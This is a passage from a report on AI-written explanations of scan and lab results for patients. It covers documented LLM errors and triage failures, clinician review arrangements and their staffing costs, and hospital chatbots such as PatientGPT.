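The roofer's treatment may therefore depend on a few words about his ligaments. An explanation that doesn't mention the ligaments makes his injury sound like a 2, and one that drops only the word "possible" makes it sound like a 5. Even the best model in the stress test by Paschali and colleagues often dropped such words.

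The points for nerve injury also can't come from the report, because they depend on an examination. The man's score rises from 4 to 6 if the physician finds that an injured nerve root has weakened his foot.

A surgeon would not rely on the score alone. The patient in *Nonoperative Management in Intact Burst Fracture Patient* scored 5, and his doctors still treated him without an operation. According to the same report, the surgeon decides whether an MRI is needed to check the ligaments. *Minimal Clinically Important Difference (MCID) and Long-Term Prospective Validation* drew on patients from 14 hospitals in several countries, and their treatment followed each hospital's usual practice and the surgeon's judgement.

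| The roofer's question | What an explanation of the report can say | What the surgeon decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is my spine stable? | The ligaments may be injured | Whether he needs an MRI, and how he should lie until then |
| Do I need an operation? | Nothing reliable | Operation, brace or neither, after considering the nerves, ligaments and shape of the spine |
| Can I get up? | Nothing | When he may stand, and what he may lift in the following weeks |
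| What happens next? | Any further scan the radiologist suggested | Whether he stays, moves to another hospital or goes home, and when to repeat the X-rays |

A model could easily fill the second row with "most of these fractures heal in a brace", but nobody has yet decided whether a brace is suitable for the roofer. Only four of the 112 patients with a brace in *Radiographic Outcomes of Thoracolumbar AOSpine A3 and A4 Fractures* (Page, Parmar and colleagues, 2022) later needed surgery, which seems to support the model's sentence, but doctors had already decided that a brace was suitable for those patients. Doctors also disagree about whether braces help. *Thoracolumbar Sacral Orthosis for Spinal Fractures* (Mehta, Yusuf and colleagues, 2022) cites studies that found no significant benefit for pain or function and linked long use to skin damage and weaker back muscles.

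The most urgent question is whether the patient can get up. *A Case of Delayed Paraplegia Following Missed Diagnosis on Computed Tomography* warns that incomplete burst fractures with ligament injury become dangerous to the nerves once the patient starts moving. It describes a man whose first CT reading mentioned only an incomplete burst fracture. Doctors noticed subtle fractures at the back of his spine when they looked at the images again, and he later became paraplegic. The case didn't involve AI, and it can't show how often this happens, but an LLM given the first reading would have repeated its mistake.

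The roofer also needs to know the warning signs of nerve compression, which include new weakness or numbness in the legs, numbness around the groin or buttocks, trouble passing urine, and loss of bladder or bowel control. The list should be complete because patients may not have every sign. *Contiguous Burst Fractures of the Lumbar Spine* describes a man who couldn't lift his right foot and had lost feeling in parts of both legs, but had no incontinence. A text that listed only incontinence would not have prompted him to seek help.

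The same paper reports general agreement that doctors should at first treat every acute fracture in this part of the spine as unstable. The emergency physician can follow that rule without a surgeon by keeping the roofer lying still and telling him why, but shouldn't approve a statement that the fracture is stable.

### What LLMs write from emergency records

An LLM can do more with the emergency physician's notes than with a scan report alone, but it still makes mistakes about the plan. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) told a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to summarise the notes from 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department without adding anything. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors, while 42% contained invented information and 47% omitted something relevant.

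The researchers counted 48 invented items. In 15 of them, GPT-4 had filled gaps where personal details had been removed, which wouldn't happen with an ordinary record. Another 27 concerned follow-up, medicines or advice about returning to the emergency department. In one summary, GPT-4 wrote that the patient would see rheumatology and neurology, though the notes mentioned neither. A patient who believed this might wait for a call that never came. Some of the invented warnings could have been sensible, but the physician had not recorded giving them.

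Most of the errors had little potential for harm, with an average score of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. Three scored 4 or more, meaning they could lead to permanent harm. In one of these three, the summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke alert.

Omissions were also the main problem in a Swiss test that von Wedel, Thiele and colleagues (2024) reported in an abstract for the *43rd International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote plain-language summaries for 30 emergency patients. Two clinicians found no new medical errors, but only eight summaries covered every item on a list of what a doctor must tell a patient before discharge.

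The best comparison with newer models involves records that doctors write for each other. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, studied 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1 used colleagues' earlier notes to write the senior physician's first ward-round record, which sets out the diagnosis and treatment plan. Three emergency physicians assessed these records and the originals without knowing the source of each.

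| | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality (out of 25) | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |
| Average errors per record | 2.56 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Average potential harm (0 to 7) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Records with a harm score of 4 or more | 8 | 5 | 2 |

DeepSeek received the highest quality scores even though its records contained the most errors. In one record, a patient with depression had a scratch on the arm, and DeepSeek attributed it to a skin disease that the notes did not mention. A doctor reading this could easily overlook possible self-harm.

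Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in high-harm records (P = 0.02). However, a standard chi-squared test on the counts of 8, 5 and 2 gives a P value of about 0.16, so the difference could well be due to chance. They report no significant difference in average harm scores, but their averages and standard deviations imply a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The physicians' records were therefore probably safer, though the high-harm counts are weak evidence for this.

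### How patients could come to harm

Researchers have shown that emergency patients misunderstand their instructions and that LLMs make relevant mistakes. But they don't appear to have tracked patients who went home with AI-written explanations to measure the resulting harm. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that these explanations injure emergency patients.

False reassurance is the most serious danger, because some fractures get worse after a mild start. *A Comparison of Cervical and Thoracolumbar Fractures* examined patients with diffuse idiopathic skeletal hyperostosis, a condition that stiffens the spine. Of 132 patients with a fracture in the middle or lower back and no initial spinal cord injury, 31 later developed one. More than half of the patients who got worse had been hurt in a minor accident, such as a fall from standing. The researchers suggest that mild injuries and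 the lack of nerve symptoms misled both patients and doctors. AI was not involved in these cases, but an AI-written explanation saying "your nerves are fine" could encourage the same mistake.

Needless alarm is less dangerous but could be common. "Unstable" describes how a fracture may behave under load, but a frightened patient could take it to mean that he is about to be paralysed. In the San Francisco study, one of GPT-4's summaries attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The study did not show the summaries to patients, so it could not measure the distress such mistakes cause.

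Patients could also make a wrong decision about treatment or follow-up. The roofer might go back to work because the explanation didn't include advice to stop, or cancel an appointment because he read that most fractures heal on their own. Incidental findings are a particular risk because they often cause no symptoms that would remind anyone to follow up. In the New York departments, 69% of discharge papers included test results, although some of the other patients had not needed tests. Neither that study nor the one by Sing and colleagues checked whether patients received the right follow-up, so the share of incidental findings that nobody pursues is unknown. A hospital could estimate it by reviewing 100 scan reports with incidental findings after three months to see whether each patient knew about the finding and whether anyone had acted on it.

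### Asking a chatbot whether to go back

A patient worried at night may ask a chatbot whether to return to hospital. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

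All 33 of these failures came from four cases. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of them, and diabetic ketoacidosis for the other five. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes and three other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. The researchers concluded that it failed when the danger lay in how the illness might develop. A possibly unstable fracture is dangerous for the same reason, though the study didn't include one.

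The way researchers ask the question also affects the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the standard versions of the same four emergency cases. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses in the original format, which required them to choose a letter and forbade questions. They did so in 50% of responses when they answered a naturally worded message freely, and in 21% when they answered the same message with a letter. All the free-text failures were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which counted as the 24-to-48-hour category. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient had to check or report. A real patient could provide that information but might misjudge it. The figure of 33 in 64 therefore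 shouldn't be treated as a general failure rate for chatbots.

Newer models still make such mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in four of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. In a smaller British test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended hospital for all five emergency cases, while the NHS 111 online symptom checker missed one, suggesting a call with a nurse instead.

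Chatbots may also leave out what to do if the patient gets worse. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, between 50% and 73% of the answers assessed for this advice gave it in full. The discharge papers should list the warning signs and a phone number that someone answers at night, so that the patient doesn't depend on a chatbot to recognise an emergency.

### When the alternative is a hurried conversation

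Small hospitals have no surgeon at the bedside at night to explain a test result. Without an AI-written explanation, a patient may get only a three-minute conversation in a hallway, with no mention of when to come back. An AI-written explanation that always included the warning signs could help more patients than it harmed, provided that the emergency physician checked it.

Some evidence suggests that such texts are easier to understand. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults recruited online and 791 medical and nursing students read either a conventional letter or one by GPT-4. The median comprehension score was 4 in both groups with the GPT-4 letter, compared with 2 and 3 respectively with the conventional letter. However, the volunteers weren't in pain or waiting to go home. The researchers had also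 optimised the GPT-4 letter for accessibility, so a careful human editor might have achieved the same gain.

The case is stronger for patients who don't speak the hospital's language. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reports that most American patients who prefer another language still receive instructions in English. A Spanish text with a few awkward sentences may be much more useful to a Spanish speaker than an English one, but someone fluent in both languages has to check the warnings and doses.

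Explanations could also help staff. A nurse who learns what the posterior ligamentous complex is can ask the physician whether the roofer should be standing up. This doesn't conflict with Sing and colleagues' warning about counselling without a surgeon's oversight, as long as staff use the explanation to understand the report and still call the surgeon about treatment.

Clinicians' enthusiasm is weaker evidence. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues, 2026), all eight clinicians who rated chatbot answers favoured using AI to educate patients and support triage, but their ratings agreed with each other little or no better than chance would predict. Preference studies have a similar limit, because a patient can prefer a text that lacks an important warning. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* is one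 such study, comparing GPT-written and clinicians' discharge texts in emergency eye care.

*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned randomised trials of medically checked explanations in neurosurgery. Patients will read the explanations before a consultation, so they can still ask a doctor about them. The results may not apply to people who go home from an emergency department without seeing a specialist.

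### Rules for a night shift

The rules proposed here follow from the risks described above, but nobody seems to have tested them. The first is to decide in advance which findings require a call to a specialist, so that busy physicians don't have to judge each time whether they need help.

| Finding | What should happen before the patient receives the explanation |
|---|---|
| Burst fracture, or any spinal fracture with possible ligament injury | The emergency physician and spine surgeon agree on a plan, and the patient stays until they do |
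| Any spinal fracture with leg weakness, numbness or bladder trouble | The same, but the call is immediate |
| Any fracture in a stiffened spine | The same as for a burst fracture, even if the pain is mild |
| Bleeding in the brain, or another finding that needs treatment at once | A doctor tells the patient or family in person, and the text can wait |
| Probable new cancer | A doctor tells the patient in person and names who will arrange the next steps |
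| Simple compression fracture with a normal examination | The emergency physician approves the findings and warnings, and phones the surgeon about the brace and lifting |
| Incidental finding that isn't urgent | The emergency physician approves a description without reassurance and sends the primary care provider a request for follow-up |

At night, the emergency physician who examined the patient should approve the text. If his shift ends first, he should name each unapproved explanation when he hands over his patients. A nurse then goes through the approved text with the patient using teach-back, and can stop the discharge if the patient can't repeat the warning signs.

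When the physician calls the surgeon, he should read out the radiologist's exact words instead of the AI's version, and report what he found when he tested the patient's legs and asked about the bladder. He should get answers to the four questions in the roofer's table and record them before he edits the explanation. If the surgeon doesn't answer within a set time, the physician should call a second surgeon or arrange a transfer. Meanwhile, he can give the patient an explanation of the findings that makes clear what is still undecided. Withholding it may not help, because the patient could already have the source report on his phone.

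The hospital also needs a rule for changed readings. Each explanation should state whether it is based on a preliminary or a final report, and the software should record which version the patient received. If the senior radiologist changes something that affects treatment, she phones the emergency department. The physician on duty then calls the patient, withdraws the old text and approves a new one based on the final report, since the physician who approved the first version may be off duty. For life-threatening findings, Aydin and colleagues recommend a closed-loop alert, which checks that the message has arrived. Hospitals could use a similar system here, keeping the task open until someone has spoken to the patient. For smaller changes, a corrected text and a portal message the next day may be enough.

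Suppose the senior radiologist looks at the roofer's CT at seven in the morning and sees a fracture at the back of the vertebra that the trainee missed. Under these rules, the roofer is still in hospital, lying flat, and the day physician can tell him about the fracture in person before the surgeon calls back.

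## Hospitals where a clinician approves every explanation

The published pilots of review before release took place in calmer settings than an emergency department at night, mainly primary care and outpatient imaging, where patients can usually wait a few hours for an approved explanation. The pilots show fairly well how the arrangement runs from day to day, but much less about how many mistakes still reach patients.

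### From a new result to an approved text

When a primary care physician at Stanford Health Care orders a blood test, an X-ray or a biopsy, the hospital's own software uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM made by Anthropic, to draft a plain-language comment on the technical results. The physician reads each draft and edits it if necessary before sending it, but doesn't have to use it (Armitage, 2025, *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*).

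Other hospitals can now buy something similar. Epic (2025) scheduled AI-written result comments for the last quarter of 2025. Memorial Hermann (2026), in Houston, announced in September that its clinicians were using Epic's assistant, Art, which drafts the comment while the clinician is looking at the laboratory or imaging result. CAP Today (2026) reports that laboratory directors discussed an Epic pilot at a June 2026 roundtable, where one advised colleagues to "proceed with caution".

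How often a clinician has to check a draft depends partly on what triggers it. Blood tests from one order often finish at different times. A Stanford clinician complained that the software rewrote the comment whenever another result from the same order arrived, even though the earlier results already had comments. A physician who approves "all your results are normal" before the last result arrives might have to withdraw it later.

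The draft also depends on which parts of the record the software gives the model. One Stanford clinician liked seeing a patient's earlier results alongside the new ones. Others wanted the drafts to reflect recent visit notes. Suppose a man's potassium is slightly low two weeks after his doctor started him on a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water and salt. Without the visit notes, the draft might describe this as a mild, common abnormality and suggest eating bananas. His doctor would suspect the drug and might change the dose.

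The reviewer is normally the clinician who ordered the test, but doctors also cover for each other. One Stanford clinician found the drafts especially useful when covering a colleague's inbox, which makes sense because writing about a stranger's results takes longer. But a covering doctor also knows less about the patient, so they are less likely to notice that a comment doesn't fit.

Hospitals differ in whether they tell patients that AI helped draft a message. At UC San Diego, messages drafted with AI carry a notice that part of the text "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*. UW Health in Wisconsin doesn't label such messages because nurses review, edit and send them, a spokesperson told WPR. If a notice says that a physician edited the text, the software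 should attach it only when the physician did.

To learn from the arrangement later, a hospital has to keep the draft, the explanation the clinician sent, the version of the source report and the approver's name. It can then see which drafts people use. In the New York logs reported in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, for example, use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital improved its prompts. Logs can also record how long a draft was open, but not whether the clinician compared it with the report.

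### What happened at Stanford, Vermont and Emory

Stanford tried its tool with 10 primary care physicians for a month and then with 24 for two months. It invited many more clinicians to use it between January and March 2025. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey conducted afterwards. Of the 244 clinicians who used the tool at least once, 93 replied. Among these, 85% found it easy to use, 72% found it useful for laboratory results and 63% for imaging. Most (83%) expected to keep using it, but only 54% thought it was ready for broad use.

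Respondents estimated that a draft saved them a median of 1.1 minutes per result. Estimates ranged from five minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost, and nobody measured the actual times. When Stanford introduced drafted replies to patients' messages, clinicians felt less burdened even though measured reading and writing times did not change. The same could be true here. The survey results may also be too favourable if clinicians who tried the tool once and gave up were less likely to reply.

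The written comments were less favorable about accuracy than about convenience. Of 16 comments on accuracy, 13 were negative, including complaints that drafts skipped some laboratory values or explained them incorrectly. One clinician objected to the phrase "this is common for your age". Another said the drafts covered results that that clinician had often skipped. One respondent used the feature less because patients wrote back with more questions. The explanations may have confused those patients, or helped them understand enough to ask.

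The Vermont trial, reported in *The Impact of Large Language Model-Generated Radiology Report Summaries on Patient Comprehension* (Berigan, Short and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned patients to four groups. All 99 patients could read the standard report. One group received only that report, and another also received a summary from Google's Bard. A third group received the report and a version from Scanslated, a company whose software turns reports into interactive web pages. The fourth received all three. Two of the paper's eight authors listed Scanslated as an affiliation.

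According to AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*, 41 of the 51 LLM summaries (80%) needed editing before release, usually to remove suggestions about prognosis, treatment or causes. Bard, not Scanslated, wrote these summaries. The delays of three to four days that Naidu and colleagues describe almost certainly come from this trial too.

The odds of reporting a better understanding were about three times as high with the Scanslated version as with the standard report alone, and about five times as high with both the Scanslated version and the LLM summary. AuntMinnie reports no such gain for patients who received only the LLM summary. Adding the LLM summary to Scanslated's version may have helped, but with roughly 25 patients per group, the difference between three and five could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore weak evidence that an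 edited LLM summary helps by itself.

Researchers at Emory University in Atlanta recruited 100 outpatients before scheduled scans in summer 2025, according to RT Medical. GPT-5 summarised each report, and radiologists on the team edited the summary. Patients then received a login to a web application with the summary, explanations of medical terms and a short AI-generated video. Their median rating of their own comprehension rose from 4 to 5 out of 5, and 48% considered the summary the most helpful feature.

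The median was already 4 at the start, so it could rise by only one point. Patients received the summary, the explained terms and the video together, so the rise can't be attributed to the summary alone.

| | Stanford | Vermont | Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Bard | GPT-5 |
| Reviewer | Primary care clinician | Trial reviewers | Radiologists |
| Editing | No edit rate published | 41 of 51 summaries | About 25 words removed and 0.13 added per summary |
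| Time | Estimated saving of 1.1 minutes per result | Release delayed by days | No editing time reported |
| Patients' understanding | Not measured | Self-rated; better with Scanslated or both versions | Self-rated; median rose from 4 to 5 |
| Main gap | Errors left in the comments patients received | Tested comprehension | Tested comprehension, and a group without the app |

None of the three pilots appears to have measured how many errors remained after review, the figure a hospital would most want before copying one of them.

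### What frequent editing shows

Review changed what patients read in Vermont, where reviewers edited 80% of drafts and removed predictions and treatment advice that a radiology report may not support. The edit rate does not prove that review works, however, since it also means that most drafts were unfit to send by the reviewers' standard. A better prompt might have prevented many of the edits, because a few kinds of statement caused most of the problems.

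A high edit rate also doesn't mean that a reviewer catches many errors. Suppose two physicians each review 100 drafts that contain 20 errors in total. The first edits 80 drafts, mostly for style, and corrects 6 of the errors. The second edits only 15 drafts and corrects 15 errors. The first looks more diligent in the logs but has caught 30% of the errors, compared with 75% for the second.

Measures of how much a text changed have the same problem. Guo and colleagues found that researchers commonly use edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns the draft into the final text. If each word added or removed counts as one change, changing "your kidneys are working normally" to "your kidneys are not working normally" counts as one, and deleting "please don't hesitate to contact us if you have any questions" counts as 11, although only the first edit could prevent harm.

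If each of the 100 Emory patients had one summary, the radiologists removed about 2,475 words in total and added about 13. The sentence "The scan also shows a small nodule in your left lung" has 11 words, so the radiologists could have restored very few missing findings. By comparison, 7% of the texts in the trial of simplified cancer reports had omissions. GPT-5 may have left out much less, the outpatient reports may have been simpler, or the radiologists may have missed some omissions.

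A hospital can't tell whether a falling edit rate means better drafts or less careful reviewers until independent clinicians compare a random sample of drafts, approved texts and source reports. This comparison would show how many errors the model made and how many the reviewer removed, missed or introduced. A scoring guide described in AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports* could make such checks more consistent, although its developers say it needs further validation.

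### Would patients accept a text that nobody checked?

Li and colleagues at Emory asked 100 patients how they would feel about AI summaries that a physician had not edited. A slim majority of 54% said they would be comfortable (28% somewhat and 26% very), but with so few patients the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 64%. The researchers emphasised the patients' reservations and the importance of professional oversight.

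The answers may also be too positive, because radiologists had already edited the summaries in the app. Patients didn't see the roughly 25 words that radiologists had cut from each summary, some of which could have been wrong or alarming. It would be more informative to show people the draft with the radiologist's deletions marked and then ask the same question.

Other evidence suggests that patients accept these explanations cautiously. Alabed and colleagues cite a study in which 32 patients rated their trust in a simplified report at 4.09 out of 5 and in the radiologist's report at 4.48. They also cite research in which patients supported AI-written explanations only if clinicians supervised them, and wanted to see the original report beside the simplified one. A hospital can provide both fairly easily, and the patient can then show the original to another doctor if the explanation seems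 odd.

Patients' comfort doesn't show whether review is necessary. Someone who is comfortable with an unreviewed text is no more likely to notice that it omits a nodule than someone who is nervous about it. Hospitals should ask about comfort mainly to decide how to describe the service.

### Seventeen hours a day

The cost of universal review is simple to estimate:

Clinician hours per day = explanations per day × minutes per review ÷ 60

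A hospital that produces 1,000 reports a day and spends one minute reviewing each explanation needs 16.7 clinician hours a day (1,000 × 1 ÷ 60), or a little over two eight-hour shifts. Over a year, that is about 6,100 hours, or between three and four full-time clinicians if each works 1,800 hours. One minute is optimistic for a long CT report, because the reviewer has to read both the report and the explanation. At two minutes each, the daily total would be 33 hours.

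This is why Alabed and colleagues doubt that radiology departments can check every explanation. Nearly all of this work would be new for radiologists, because they don't normally write to patients. But for a primary care physician who already comments on results, the draft replaces some of her own writing.

It is unclear whether editing an AI draft saves clinicians time. CAP Today's *Stanford clinicians use AI to draft lab test result comments* (2025) calls it debatable whether people find it easier to edit someone else's document or write their own. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomised pilot at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025, in which 17 eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing LLM drafts. Doctors who edited drafts finished the summaries an average of 59 seconds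 sooner, but the uncertainty range ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, so the drafts may have saved no time. The referrals took longer with a draft. These documents were for other doctors, so the results could differ for patient explanations.

When drafts make result comments easier to write, physicians may also write more of them. In the Stanford survey, 42% of respondents felt motivated to send comments more often. Suppose a physician used to write 10 comments a day at three minutes each. If each draft saves her 1.1 minutes, she can send about 16 in the same 30 minutes. Her patients would get more explanations, which may well be worth it, but the hospital can't also count on shorter working days.

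### Ways to reduce the work

One option is to draft an explanation only when a patient asks for it. The best evidence that this would save work comes from children's hospitals at Stanford and Duke, which offered families Scanslated's interactive reports through the patient portal. A classification algorithm, not an LLM, converted the reports automatically. The rollout covered 391,713 scans from January 2024 to November 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Patient-friendly radiology reports improve family comprehension*. Families viewed the standard report for about half of the scans but the patient-friendly version for only 9%.

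If clinicians had spent one minute checking a version of each of those reports, the work would have taken about 6,500 hours. Checking only the versions that families opened would have taken about 590 hours. At a hospital with 1,000 reports a day, the same 9% would mean 90 reviews, or 1.5 hours of work a day.

Low use doesn't prove low need, however. Some families may not have noticed the link, and 92.6% of survey respondents said the explanations and diagrams had improved their understanding. People who struggle most with a portal may also be the least likely to request help. Patients who do ask have to wait for the review, probably with the technical report already open. The hospital could reduce these problems by putting a clearly worded request button beside every report and letting nurses request an explanation for patients who seem confused.

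A hospital could instead offer explanations only for certain tests. Families at Stanford and Duke opened the patient-friendly version for 19.7% of MRI scans and 18.9% of CT scans, but only 5.4% of X-rays. Limiting the service to CT and MRI would therefore leave out many texts that few people read. Review time would fall by less than the number of reports, because CT and MRI reports are longer. If 200 of the 1,000 daily reports were for CT or MRI scans and each review took two minutes, reviewing them would take 6.7 hours a day. For normal X-rays, a radiologist could write a few standard sentences once, and the hospital could reuse them without an LLM.

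The ordering clinician can also review the explanation while reading the result, as clinicians do at Stanford and Memorial Hermann. This avoids the delay of sending the text to someone else.

| Arrangement for 1,000 reports a day | Reviews | Minutes per review | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists check every explanation | 1,000 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Patients request explanations for 9% of reports | 90 | 1 | 1.5 |
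| CT and MRI reports only (assumed to be 200) | 200 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Ordering clinicians check every explanation | 1,000 | 1 | 16.7, spread over everyone who orders tests |

Dividing review among ordering clinicians doesn't reduce the total work. With 250 ordering clinicians, each would review an average of four explanations a day, but some order far more tests than others. An emergency physician who orders 20 scans during a shift would spend 20 minutes on review while other patients waited. The physician is also more likely to be interrupted than a radiologist in a reading room, and reviewers miss many errors even in simulations. Ordering clinicians should therefore get protected time for review, or the hospital should combine this arrangement with one that reduces the number of explanations.

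Under all of these options, a clinician approves every explanation that a patient receives. Hospitals that check only some explanations accept that a patient may act on one that no clinician has read.

### Nurses as first reviewers

Nurses in several health systems already review LLM drafts, though most of these are replies to patients' messages. UW Health says it began with a small group of physicians in April 2023 and added its first nurses that September. They check each draft for accuracy, tone and information before replying. HealthExec's *UW Health pilots AI for patient communications* reports that 75 nurses in more than 30 departments had sent over 3,000 messages this way, some of them about the status of test results. A draft about whether a result is ready is much easier to check than an explanation of what the result means.

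In at least one UW Health department, only experienced nurses may use the tool. A nurse there told WPR that the department didn't want drafts to sway clinical decisions, and that she sometimes discards a draft altogether. The restriction is sensible because a nurse who has seen hundreds of similar cases has her own idea of the right answer. It also means a hospital can't assign review to whoever is free.

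Nurses may like the drafts more than doctors do. Nearly 70 clinicians at UCHealth in Colorado tried drafted replies between September 2023 and March 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nurses like AI for MyChart messages* reports that registered nurses rated the tool more favourably than physicians, advanced practice clinicians or medical assistants did. Nurses were also the most likely to say that it helped them stay within their scope of practice and reduced the need to forward messages.

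Fewer forwarded messages would save doctors time, but fluent drafts could also lead nurses to answer questions they would otherwise have rightly passed on. To find out, the hospital would have to check whether nurses could safely answer the messages they kept.

Initial pilots at the Mayo Clinic saved nurses around 30 seconds per message, according to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*. Epic sells the software, so independent timing would be more convincing. The clinic expected to save 1,500 hours a month by giving the software to all its registered and licensed practical nurses, which would require about 180,000 messages a month at 30 seconds each. These savings are on messages that nurses would have answered anyway. If nobody previously wrote to patients about their scans, reviewing an explanation adds work for the nurse.

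No health system seems to have published results from having nurses check explanations of scans before a doctor does. In such a system, nurses could approve definitions and plain descriptions that match the report, but would have to forward anything about treatment, prognosis or urgency to a physician. If nurses spent one minute on each of 1,000 explanations and physicians spent another minute on each of the 200 forwarded to them, the hospital would need 16.7 nurse hours and 3.3 physician hours. Physicians would spend 13.3 fewer hours than if they reviewed all 1,000 themselves, but total staff time would rise by 3.3 hours.

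The arrangement would depend heavily on which texts nurses forwarded. For the woman with the fractured vertebra, a nurse could confirm that the explanation mentions both the fracture and the adrenal nodule, but would forward "you can start gentle exercise next week" to the emergency physician.

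## Systems that answer patients first or send only some texts for review

A hospital that doesn't have enough clinicians to approve every explanation can send some to patients without review. It might have a chatbot answer immediately, hold only personal advice for review, use a second model to choose which texts a clinician sees, or review a sample afterwards. Hospitals can combine these arrangements. PatientGPT, one of the best-documented examples, combines instant answers with an automatic check and a review of a small daily sample.

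### A portal chatbot that answers at once

Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, introduced PatientGPT in March 2026. K Health, which Hartford partly owns, developed it. Patients log in to the portal and type a question, and the software draws on their medical records, so they don't have to upload anything.

PatientGPT handles general questions differently from questions about a patient's own symptoms, according to Palmer (2026), in *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role*. It answers general questions from a large store of medical knowledge and sometimes adds details from the patient's record. If the patient asks about her own symptoms, as happened about a third of the time in early testing, it switches to a brisker interview based partly on fixed clinical flowcharts. It then directs her to her own doctor, a video visit, urgent care or the emergency department.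 Once it has recommended urgent or emergency care, it does not answer anything else.

Clinicians can read a summary of the conversation before a visit, and the patient can paste the summary into a message to her doctor. This may save time at the appointment, but it can't protect her from a wrong answer before then. If PatientGPT wrongly told the woman with the fractured vertebra that she needed no follow-up, she would have no reason to book the visit where someone might notice the mistake. The switch to the interview also depends on what she mentions. She might ask only what "compression fracture" means, get a correct answer, and never bring up her trouble passing urine because she doesn't know it matters.

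The claims in this table come from a press release by Hartford HealthCare & K Health (2026), and the results from Palmer's report.

| The companies' claim | Published result |
|---|---|
| It helps patients understand laboratory results in plain language | Apparently no figures on how accurate these explanations are |
| It passes the patient to a clinician whenever "ambiguity or risk persists" | It failed in 8.5% of high-risk test scenarios, in some cases by underestimating urgent symptoms |
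| Independent AI agents check its answers against clinical guidance | Apparently no figures on how many errors they catch |
| It does not "operate autonomously" | Clinicians monitored every conversation in the pilot, but planned to read only about 20 a day afterwards |

The 8.5% comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, so it isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. Adam Rodman, an internist who studies clinical reasoning, told Palmer that such a rate is not unusual, and that a very low one would suggest the testers hadn't tried hard enough. But the figure is hard to interpret because Hartford didn't specify which scenarios it used.

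K Health's founder said that a pilot of 400 real conversations found no apparent safety problems. Even with no failures in 400 conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 134, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If only a third of the conversations were about symptoms, the limit for those would be about one in 45. *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?* (Cheney, 2026) describes a smaller analysis of 200 interactions, which could miss even more.

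It is also unclear how quickly use grew. Palmer wrote in April that Hartford would offer PatientGPT to tens of thousands of patients that week, but in May the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) still described a pilot with nearly 400 conversations, a count that may have been out of date.

Other hospitals have gone ahead without waiting for more data. Novant Health announced its own version in July (Pennic (2026), in *Novant Health Partners with K Health*) and Atlantic Health in August (Pennic (2026), in *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*). Epic offers a portal chatbot called Emmie, which Sutter Health first tried with fewer than 100 people. Reid Health, in Indiana and Ohio, started with a feature that answers questions about results in the record and planned to add one that explains radiology reports. According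 to EMARKETER's *Atlantic Health brings PatientGPT into MyChart portal for personalized health guidance*, Amazon's One Medical has an assistant that explains laboratory results from members' records. TechTarget's *3 considerations for health systems adopting AI chatbots* describes some more cautious health systems that use AI only to help patients write to their clinicians.

Researchers have published little about what happens to patients after such launches. Systematic reviews consistently identify this as a critical gap, according to *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease.

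### Withholding advice until a physician approves it

A chatbot can also interview the patient but leave the conclusions to a physician. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), using a version of AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nearly all the researchers work for Google.

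The chatbot asks about symptoms, medicines and past illnesses. Before each reply goes out, a second AI agent checks it for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, a third agent writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician compares these with the transcript, makes changes, and either approves the message or arranges another consultation.

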